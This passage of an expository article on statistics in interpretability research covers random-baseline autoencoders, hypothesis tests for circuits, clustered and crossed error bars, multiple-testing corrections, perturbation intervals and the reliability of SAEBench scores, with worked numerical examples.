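In the causal editing test, researchers copy some latents' values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit works if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language its people speak. The score averages success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others.

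The near-match of 0.73 and 0.72 looks like a devastating result, but "near random" leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting vector $s$ is almost at right angles to any particular direction $t$ that might be useful. Training can move the decoder vector to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,t,$$

which still has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point but now has a similarity of 0.6 to $t$. Two unrelated vectors in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn. For one of their two ways of drawing starting vectors, Korznikov and colleagues even matched the covariance of real activations, so those vectors retained some information about the data before any training.

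The autoencoders with a completely fixed part did worse on causal editing. The gap is larger than the raw scores suggest, because an edit that changes nothing would preserve every other fact and score about 0.5. Above that baseline, the fully trained autoencoder gained 0.22 and the one with a fixed encoder gained 0.13. Explained variance also differed clearly between the fully trained autoencoder and the others. Scores for probing on a single latent differed least, and the fixed decoder matched full training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, because among tens of thousands, some will match any concept by chance, and the test picks the best. This is the same selection effect as taking the largest of 50 patching estimates, and it also affects comparisons on SAEBench, the test suite that includes the probing task.

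Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on autoencoders, and the evidence supports little more than that. A score of 0.73 on causal editing does not show that a new type of autoencoder has found the model's own features. Clearly beating all three baselines would be better evidence.

### Does a circuit beat a random circuit?

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces five tests for a proposed circuit. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under it (here, at the 5% level).

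| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference | A circuit passes if the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | The full model | Does not reject the null |
| Independence | With the circuit disabled, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The same scores, shuffled between prompts | Does not reject the null |
| Minimality | Removing an edge changes the score more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges would | Edges from random paths added to the circuit | Does not reject the null for any edge |
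| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | 100 random circuits | Rejects the null |
| Partial necessity | Disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling a random one at most 90% of the time | 100 random circuits | Rejects the null |

To make a random circuit, the researchers take random paths from the model's input to its output until they have enough edges. To count as sufficient, the proposed circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random ones. Beating 91 would not be enough, because a circuit that beats 90% of all random circuits would often beat 91 in a sample of 100.

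Shi and colleagues applied the first three tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts on which the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
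|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Passed by construction | Passed (1.00) | Passed |
| Induction | Failed (3%) | Passed (0.67) | Passed |
| IOI | Failed (24%) | Failed (0.01) | Failed |
| Greater-Than | Failed (7%) | Failed (below 0.001) | Failed |
| Docstring | Failed (10%) | Failed (0.01) | Disputed |

Shi and colleagues' paper contradicts itself about whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as passing, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without losing faithfulness.

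Failing the equivalence test is less serious than it sounds, because the result depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

All four circuits did much better against random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. The 90% figure is impressive, but it partly reflects how easily a large random circuit can miss an essential edge. If a task needs 22 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of being included, all 22 are present only about 10% of the time ($0.9^{22}$).

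The results for partial necessity depended on which random circuits the researchers used for comparison. Disabling any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than disabling random circuits from the rest of the model, but the Docstring circuit failed the test when the random circuits came from the whole model. Oddly, for IOI and Greater-Than, disabling the entire model did less damage than disabling the circuit alone when the researchers replaced activations with values from a counterfactual prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from disabling a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

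### Why a pass can mean too little data

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A circuit passes if the test does not reject this hypothesis, and a test on a small dataset can easily fail to reject a false hypothesis. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on only 2 of 10 prompts. By Shi and colleagues' formula, the p-value is 0.18, so the circuit passes the equivalence test. If the same circuit outscores the model on 20 of 100 prompts, it clearly fails, so a researcher who collects more data can get a worse result for the same circuit.

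Correcting for multiple tests has a similar effect on minimality. The more edges researchers test, the stronger the evidence they need to call any one of them unnecessary, so the test of each edge is more lenient in a larger circuit.

A researcher who wants to claim equivalence should reverse the null hypothesis, so that it says the circuit outscores the model on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. The researcher can reject this hypothesis only if the 90% confidence interval for the share lies entirely between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Even if the circuit outscores the model on exactly half of the prompts, passing takes at least 68 prompts. With this test, more data makes a good circuit more likely to pass.

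Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. This matters most for the induction circuit, the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test. Its measured dependence, on a dataset of 40 sequences, rounded to 0.001, as did that of the IOI circuit, which failed. The values aren't strictly comparable across tasks and datasets, but the induction circuit may have passed because the test lacked statistical power, rather than because the circuit is complete.

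The same caution applies to claims that random and trained autoencoders score alike. The interpretability scores of 0.88 and 0.90 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment come from a single run with 200 latents for each autoencoder. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between latents, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.00 to 0.04. Whether the scores match depends on how large a difference would matter, which researchers should decide before comparing them.

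### Random controls vary too

A random circuit, network or set of heads is one draw from many, so a control needs error bars as much as the finding does. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* illustrates this by redrawing its random controls. The model's task was to continue a repeated pair of tokens in sequences of otherwise random tokens. The table shows its accuracy with no heads disabled and with random sets of heads disabled.

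| Model | No heads disabled | Original random set | Mean of eight further sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

The original set was representative for OLMo 1B but not for Pythia 1B, where disabling it increased accuracy ninefold. That increase would be remarkable if it were typical, but none of the eight further sets had such a large effect, and one reduced accuracy to 0.65%.

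The conclusion about Pythia 1B's circuit still holds, because disabling the circuit reduced accuracy to 0%, lower than disabling any of the nine random sets did. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the difference between control and circuit is 36 percentage points with the original set but less than one point with the least favourable set. With nine random sets, the smallest possible p-value by rank alone is 1/10, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level on that basis.

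A random set can also contain heads that contribute to the task. With a stricter definition of the circuit in OLMoE, disabling the circuit reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 0%, but disabling random heads from the same layers also reduced it, to 1.30%. The author attributes this to the many other heads with related functions in these layers. If so, the control underestimates how much the circuit matters, and the random heads are not a baseline with nothing to find.

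The author's rule requires only one random set if its effect is small and at least five otherwise, so the number of sets depends on the first draw. If the first random set in Pythia 1B had happened to leave accuracy near 4%, the control would have looked unremarkable and nobody would have had a reason to draw another.

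## How should the uncertainty be calculated?

An error bar describes how much a result would change if someone repeated part of the study, so its width depends on which part they repeat. New prompts from the same templates may change a result only slightly, while new templates or a new training run may change it a great deal. A workable procedure therefore starts from the claim:

1. Name the population that the claim covers, such as "sentences in which one person gives something to another".
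2. Find the independent unit, which is whatever a second researcher would draw afresh when repeating the study.
3. Reduce the data to one number per unit, or resample whole units.
4. Report the effect in its original units, with a 95% confidence interval and the number of independent units.

The second step matters most. Many tests also assume a bell curve or equal variances, and violating those assumptions often does little harm. But treating related measurements as independent can produce an extremely small p-value from pure noise.

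### Ten templates with 100 prompts each

Suppose a researcher patches one attention head on 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of ten templates, and the logit difference falls by 0.30 on average. The effect on prompt $j$ of template $t$ is

$$y_{tj} = \mu + a_t + e_{tj},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all templates of this kind, $a_t$ is a shift that all prompts from template $t$ share, and $e_{tj}$ is the remaining variation. Let the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the remaining variation a standard deviation of 1.0.

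A researcher who treats the prompts as independent adds the two variances and divides by 1,000, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1.25/1000} \approx 0.035$ and an interval of ±0.07. But 100 prompts from one template share a single draw of $a_t$, so there are only ten draws of it to average over. The correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{10} + \frac{1.0^2}{1000}} \approx 0.161.$$

Ten templates leave nine degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.26 and the margin of error is ±0.36. The interval around the estimate of 0.30 is now −0.06 to 0.66 instead of 0.23 to 0.37, so the head may have no average effect. If researchers repeated the study with new templates, intervals as narrow as the original would contain the true average only about a third of the time.

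The researcher can calculate the standard error correctly without special software by averaging the effects within each template and treating the ten averages as the data. Their standard deviation is about 0.51, so the standard error is 0.51/√10, or about 0.161.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.187 | ±0.42 |
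| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.161 | ±0.36 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.158 | ±0.36 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.116 | ±0.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.059 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 | ±0.07 |

In the original design, the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Using ten times as many prompts per template barely narrows the interval, whereas spreading the same 1,000 prompts over 100 templates cuts it to a third of its width.

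The narrow interval would be roughly right if the researcher only wanted the average for these ten templates. Differences between templates would then add no uncertainty, and the standard error would be $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032. For the broader claim, even ±0.36 is too narrow, because researchers write templates themselves instead of drawing them at random, and often write similar ones, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI.

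The example also shows why the effect should be reported in its original units (step 4). Researchers often standardise an effect by dividing it by a standard deviation, but the result depends on which standard deviation they use. Here, the same head and data give 0.27 with the standard deviation of single prompts and 0.59 with the standard deviation of template averages.

### Choosing the independent unit

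| Claim | Independent unit | What does not add independent units |
|---|---|---|
| A head matters for a task, however people phrase it | Template | More prompts from the same template |
| A probe can tell whether an answer will be correct | Question | More tokens from the same answer |
| One type of autoencoder has better latents than another | Trained autoencoder | More latents from the same autoencoder |
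| Training of a certain kind produces a certain circuit | Trained model | More prompts or heads in the same model |

Probes are especially easy to evaluate incorrectly because tokens from the same response tend to have similar activations. Suppose a researcher labels every token in 50 responses by whether the final answer was correct, then splits the tokens at random into training and test sets. The probe can learn to recognise each response and its label, and score well on the test set without finding anything that indicates correctness. The researcher can prevent this by putting all of a response's tokens in the same set. Using one token per response is cruder, but it is easy to explain and automatically makes the response the unit of analysis.

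Benchmark designers face the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as draws from a larger, unseen population and recommends clustered standard errors. (This is not the Miller whose team tested circuit faithfulness.) For $n$ scores $s_{i,c}$ in clusters $c$, with an overall mean of $\bar{s}$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}.$$

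The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the sum. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel, but if the scores are all high or all low together, the sum is large. The effect of the correction varied widely across three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
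| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

This formula underestimates the standard error when there are few clusters, as is often the case in interpretability experiments. With ten templates, it gives a standard error of about 0.153 instead of 0.161, and Miller's multiplier of 1.96 then gives an interval of ±0.30 instead of ±0.36. A bootstrap that redraws ten templates has the same bias. The $t$ interval on template averages is simpler and more accurate here.

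Published error bars seem to be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines for language models are 40–60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The paper's bootstrap resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

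### Resampling models instead of prompts

A claim about models in general requires resampling models, and *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* shows how much this can matter. The paper transferred tools built for one model, such as a direction that makes the model refuse requests, to a target model through a linear map between the two models' activations. It measured recovery, which is the transferred tool's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own tool.

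Each of the 11 models appears in 20 of the 110 ordered pairs. The researchers resampled the models with replacement and weighted each pair by how often its two models were drawn. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals with those from resampling pairs.

| Tool | Data used to fit the map | Mean recovery | Resampling pairs | Resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Ordinary questions | 54% | 47 to 59% | 37 to 70% |
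| Refusal | The same, plus 32 relevant prompts | 102% | 101 to 104% | 99 to 107% |
| Choosing correct answers (ARC) | Ordinary questions | 16% | 2 to 30% | −23 to 46% |
| Choosing correct answers (ARC) | The same, plus candidate answers to 10 questions per dataset | 43% | 31 to 53% | 8 to 69% |

In the third row, the choice of unit changes the conclusion. Resampling pairs suggests that the tool transfers slightly, while resampling models leaves open the possibility that it does not transfer at all. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because the 11 models come from only five families, and models in a family often share training data and design. The intervals also treat the average over five seeds as fixed, so they leave out variation between seeds. The researchers therefore print the range of single-seed averages next to each interval. In the last row, that range is 14% to 65%.

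### Seeds crossed with templates

Each prompt belongs to a template, but seeds and templates are crossed, meaning that a researcher can test every seed on every template. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark drew wide attention to a problem in how researchers analysed crossed data. They tested many people on the same few words but calculated uncertainty as if only the people were a sample, so they had no basis for generalising to other words. The remedy is to treat both people and words as random draws, which statisticians call crossed random effects.

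Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector in each of five retrained copies of a model and tests all five on the same ten templates. Let the standard deviation be 0.3 between seeds, 0.5 between templates and 0.4 for what remains. The standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{5} + \frac{0.5^2}{10} + \frac{0.4^2}{50}} \approx 0.21.$$

Treating the 50 results as independent would give a standard error of 0.10. Without that assumption, using 100 templates reduces the standard error to 0.14, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.13 because there are still only five seeds.

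Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits a related statistical model to benchmark scores, with questions or groups of questions as random effects. It gives the same results as Evan Miller's formulas when comparing two language models, and it can also compare more than two. It treats the language models as fixed, which is right for ranking six particular models, as Mandujano Reyes does. A claim about language models in general would require treating them as random too.

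When every template has the same number of prompts, a mixed model (one that combines fixed and random effects) usually adds little to a $t$ interval on template averages, and far more readers can check the averages. That is a good reason to put the simple analysis in the main text and the complex one in an appendix. But if a researcher wants to generalise over both seeds and templates, an interval based on template averages alone isn't enough, because it ignores variation between seeds.

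### Comparing two results on the same prompts

If a researcher tests two heads on the same templates, the relevant quantity is the difference on each template. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

Templates that produce a large effect for one head often do so for another, and including the covariance removes this shared variation from the standard error of the difference. Suppose each head's template averages have a standard deviation of 0.51, and the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 0.23 if the researcher ignores the pairing and 0.10 if the researcher accounts for it. A difference of 0.30 would then be significant in the paired analysis but not in the unpaired one.

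Pairing can also remove a confound. Suppose a latent seems to have related values at tokens that refer to the same person. Its values at nearby tokens are similar anyway, so the researcher should compare each pair with a random pair the same distance apart. A linear correction for distance would be less reliable, because the similarity may not decrease linearly.

The variance of the differences also determines how much data a study needs. By Miller's formula, the number of independent units that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% level is

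$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference on one unit. His example reaches 969 questions for a difference of 3 percentage points, but it contains a slip. With the variances and correlation he assumes, $v$ is 1/12 and not 1/9, so 727 questions would be enough. For the single head in the worked example, the formula gives 23 templates, or about 25 after allowing for the $t$ multiplier. With ten templates, the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 is only about 40%.

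Steering experiments often have another source of noise, because the model writes a different reply each time. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging several replies per prompt. In Miller's example, averaging two replies instead of using one reduces the variance by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature (which controls how random the replies are) just to remove this noise, because that changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between prompts.

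### Testing 144 heads at once

A researcher who tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 small should expect about seven to be significant at the 5% level even if none has an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/144, or 0.00035. With ten templates, this raises the multiplier on the standard error from 2.26 to about 5.6, so a head would need an estimated effect of about 0.90 to be significant. With 100 templates of ten prompts each, 0.22 would be enough.

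Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which is stricter than an exploratory search may need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings instead. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/144, and accepts that head and all those before it. The threshold for the twentieth head, for example, is 0.0069. If 20 heads pass, about one of them is likely to be a false finding.

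Heads tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, and a permutation test can take this into account:

1. Calculate each head's average effect on each of the ten templates.
2. Choose some templates at random and reverse the signs of their effects, for all heads at once.
3. Divide each head's mean by its standard error and record the largest result, ignoring the sign.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of templates, and accept the heads whose real results exceed 95% of the recorded values.

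If a head has no effect and its errors are symmetric, reversing the sign of a template's measured effect makes no systematic difference. The recorded values therefore show how large the biggest result tends to be by chance. Ten templates allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024.

Permutation is also a good check on any complicated analysis, because each extra step of scaling or averaging can create a pattern by itself. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole analysis and checks whether the pattern still appears. The labels have to be shuffled across independent units, so if the units are responses, all the tokens in a response get the same new label.

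A p-value of 0.02 is weak support when more prompts are easy to generate. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting their effects, only about a quarter of their significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05. If most of a paper's significant p-values fall in that range, the researchers probably had too little data or chose among several analyses. Researchers should write more prompt templates, but should decide how many before looking at the results. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

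Departures from a normal distribution can't always be ignored. One extreme value can determine a correlation, so a useful check is to recompute it using ranks instead of the values. The standard confidence interval for a correlation can also be badly wrong when extreme values are common, and a bootstrap that resamples whole units is safer.

### An interval for a circuit

The closest equivalent to a confidence interval for a circuit is a list of how often each edge appears across resamples, because a circuit is a set of edges and has no upper and lower limit. Méloux and colleagues resampled individual prompts. If the prompts come from a few templates, resampling whole templates gives a better idea of what another research team would find.

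Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn such frequencies into a guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times. If an edge appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than $\tau$, they certify it as outside, and otherwise they make no decision. With a chosen level of confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any

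$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. They report that certified language circuits needed up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee covers only small changes: with $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 5, even though each run uses only about a tenth of the examples. Replacing one template in the worked example would change 100 prompts, and to cover that change, the researcher would have to delete all but about six of the 1,000 prompts in each run. If the researcher instead deletes whole templates, a $p$ of 0.55 is enough to cover one replacement, and each run keeps four or five templates. The choice of unit therefore matters as much here as it does for a standard error. Like any stability check, the guarantee does not rule out a consistent bias in the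 search.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) counts how often edges survive a change of settings rather than a change of data. The method prunes one graph of influences for a prompt at several thresholds. It labels edges that survive every threshold as core, others that survive at least half as contingent, and the rest as noise. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the core recovered 57% of the effect of patching everything that survived at least one threshold, compared with 20% for random nodes.

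The thresholds have to use different criteria. If each is only a stricter version of the last, the core is just the edges that pass the strictest one, as happened on all 50 Gemma-2-2B prompts when Parekh used three such thresholds. Adding a threshold can also shrink the core but never enlarge it. Parekh acknowledges that the frequencies describe the chosen thresholds and provide no formal limit on false findings. The remaining edges shouldn't all be called noise, since a weak but real edge would also fail most thresholds.

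### Choices that no standard error covers

*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) proposes a framework for reporting how much results vary with analysts' choices as well as with sampling. The framework has three principles. Predictability means a model has to predict data it has not seen. Computability means the analysis has to be feasible, and researchers have to record what they left out because it required too much computation. Stability means a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data and the analysis.

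Their substitute for a confidence interval is a perturbation interval. For a patching effect, a researcher could calculate one as follows:

1. List the reasonable settings, such as ways of replacing activations, and give a reason for each.
2. Discard settings that predict the model's behaviour poorly on held-out prompts.
3. Calculate the effect under every remaining setting on many resampled sets of templates.
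4. Report the range of the results, for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

Suppose three settings give effects of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70, each with a standard error of 0.16. The middle setting alone has a range of about 0.1 to 0.5, and all three together have a range of about 0.0 to 0.8. The researcher should also report the three estimates, because the combined range doesn't show that most of the spread comes from differences between the settings.

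The second step would have removed several of Méloux and colleagues' Llama circuits, which disagreed with the full model on most prompts.

In a teaching experiment, analysts' choices affected the results about as much as sampling did. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, asked statistics students to clean the same records of about 43,000 children with head injuries, and 19 students agreed to share their results. The same rule for recommending brain scans had a false negative rate between 0.05% and 0.38%, depending on who had cleaned the data. These rates varied more than bootstrap results from any one student's version, partly because of a few outliers. Some of the variation may reflect mistakes instead of reasonable choices, so the reasons in step 1 are important.

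For circuits, the choice of analysis settings can matter far more than the choice of prompts. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings for the IOI task, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Using the same metric throughout would lower this to 59.4%, but using the same draw of prompts would lower it only to 73.1%. A bootstrap over prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

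The exact percentage depends on which combinations were selected. Mahale's selection rule kept almost every combination that used the comprehensiveness metric but only 22% of those that used sufficiency. Mahale calculates no p-values across combinations, because the combinations are a designed grid and not a random sample, and states that the intervals apply only to that grid.

Perturbation intervals have the same limitation. Yu and Kumbier acknowledge that the choice of changes is subjective and say researchers should document it so that others can dispute it. *PCS-UQ* (2025) reports that prediction intervals based on the framework contained the true outcome at the desired rate across many experiments. Researchers can check this rate for predictions because they eventually see the outcome. Nobody observes the true circuit, so a perturbation interval for a circuit describes only how the result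 varied across the alternatives tried, and how often such intervals are right is unknown.

### When only one training run is affordable

A researcher who can afford only one training run can still calculate a valid interval for that one model and limit the claim to it. The researcher could write, "In this copy of the model, patching the head lowered the logit difference by 0.30 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.66, ten templates with 100 prompts each)." The next sentence should state that the interval excludes variation between training runs because more runs were too expensive.

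Tables need the same care because readers may assume that every row is backed by the same amount of evidence. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* marks the results that come from a single seed and lists those experiments again among its limitations.

Researchers who cannot retrain a language model can often repeat less demanding parts of a study. They may be able to retrain the autoencoder or probe, draw new labelled examples, or rerun the analysis on small models that others have already trained with several seeds, such as PolyPythias. Saved checkpoints from one run cannot replace models trained with different seeds, because the checkpoints share the same starting weights and most of their training.

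Results from small models can also give a rough idea of the missing uncertainty. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds in a small model. If the large model varies as much, the standard error for a claim about the training procedure is

$$\sqrt{0.161^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.34,$$

about twice the figure for the single model. The assumption that both sizes vary equally may be wrong, so the researcher should report this as a separate, approximate figure and keep the measured interval as the main result.

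## Do standard test suites such as SAEBench make results comparable?

Two teams that publish scores for new autoencoders often differ in their language model, layer, texts, judge model and scoring code, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. A shared test suite removes most of these differences because everyone runs the same code on the same models and data. A gap between two scores then no longer comes from the setup, but a suite still leaves several things open:

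- **Training seeds.** Developers usually submit one trained autoencoder, and another seed would have given another score.
- **Judge models.** A suite can name the language model that rates descriptions of latents, but its provider may change or withdraw it.
- **Tuning to the suite.** If the test data are public, developers can try many versions and publish the one with the best score.
- **Validity.** Everyone may be measuring the wrong thing in the same way.

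### SAEBench's eight metrics

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench*, the most widely used test suite for sparse autoencoders. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used the same training texts in the same order for every autoencoder.

| Metric | What it computes |
|---|---|
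| Loss recovered | How much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Autointerpretability | How well a language model predicts, from a description, which texts activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe that may use only the one, two or five latents most relevant to a concept |
| RAVEL | Success at causal editing, the test that Korznikov and colleagues used: changing one fact while leaving others alone |
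| Feature absorption | How far a latent such as "starts with S" fails on certain words because more specific latents replace it |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing some latents lowers accuracy on dangerous biology questions without harming other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How well switching off a few latents removes a misleading cue from a probe |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |

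SCR and TPP were new. To calculate SCR, the researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The probe can use gender instead of profession, so it does badly on a balanced set with all four combinations. They then switch off the $N$ latents most closely linked to gender and measure how much accuracy returns:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

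Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy with the latents turned off, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.35, or 0.43.

TPP uses several classes, such as five professions, with one probe for each. For each class $i$, the researchers switch off the $N$ latents that matter most to its probe. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy with the latents for class $i$ off, then

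$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If the matching probe loses 0.20 on average and the other probes lose 0.03, the score is 0.17. (Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, which would give good autoencoders negative scores.)

Developers had mostly judged autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. The Matryoshka type was slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK by that standard, but with 40 to 200 active latents it came first on five of SAEBench's eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger autoencoders reconstructed activations better, but most types scored worse on absorption and SCR as they grew.

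Karvonen and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that reconstruction does not predict the other scores. It less clearly supports their broader conclusion that gains on proxy measures do not reliably carry over to practical performance, because they describe absorption and sparse probing as diagnostic tests, and simpler baseline methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks.

SAEBench requires every metric to be deterministic, so the same seed should give the same score. This helps with finding bugs but doesn't show how much the score would change with a different seed. The paper's text gives no confidence intervals or results for repeated training runs.

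They guard against noise by comparing methods at six levels of sparsity, which gives some protection. If two methods are equally good and the noise at each level is independent, one of them wins at all six levels only about 3% of the time ($2/2^6$). If the runs share a training seed, their errors may be correlated, which would make six wins weaker evidence.

### A gap of 0.02 on a leaderboard

Suppose method A scores 0.72 and method B scores 0.74. Each developer trained one autoencoder, and for both methods the standard deviation between training seeds is 0.02. The standard error of the difference is

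$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028,$$

so the gap is smaller than its own standard error. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −0.035 to 0.075. If the methods were equally good, 48% of such comparisons would produce a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. If B really were better by 0.02, A would still come out ahead 24% of the time.

| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin of error |
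|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | ±0.055, if the standard deviation is already known |
| 3 | 0.016 | ±0.045 |
| 5 | 0.013 | ±0.029 |
| 10 | 0.009 | ±0.019 |
| 17 | 0.007 | ±0.014 |

With ten runs each, a measured gap of 0.02 would barely reach statistical significance. Detecting a true difference of 0.02 with 80% probability takes 17 runs each.

The top score on a long leaderboard tends to be too high, for the same reason that the largest of many patching estimates does. With ten equally good methods and one run each, the top score is about 0.03 too high on average.

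### Testing the same autoencoder five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines how noisy SAEBench scores are and whether they measure quality. Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so this is partly self-criticism. The audit covers five of the original metrics and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to the suite after SAEBench was published.

Sae-probes uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study and fits the probes more carefully. Chanin contrasts the 113 with the five datasets in the original test. But Karvonen and colleagues made 35 yes-or-no tasks out of those five, so sae-probes has roughly three times as many tasks.

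The shared code makes results reproducible. When Chanin repeated the published evaluation of one autoencoder, eight of the nine scores compared were within 0.012 of the originals, and the ninth, SCR with 500 latents, differed by 0.042. A newer version of a software library had broken RAVEL, which ran only after a repair.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times with different seeds on one of Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders. Since the autoencoder never changed, all the variation came from the tests. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs at the 95% level is

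$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The table gives this threshold for a selection of metrics.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
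| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
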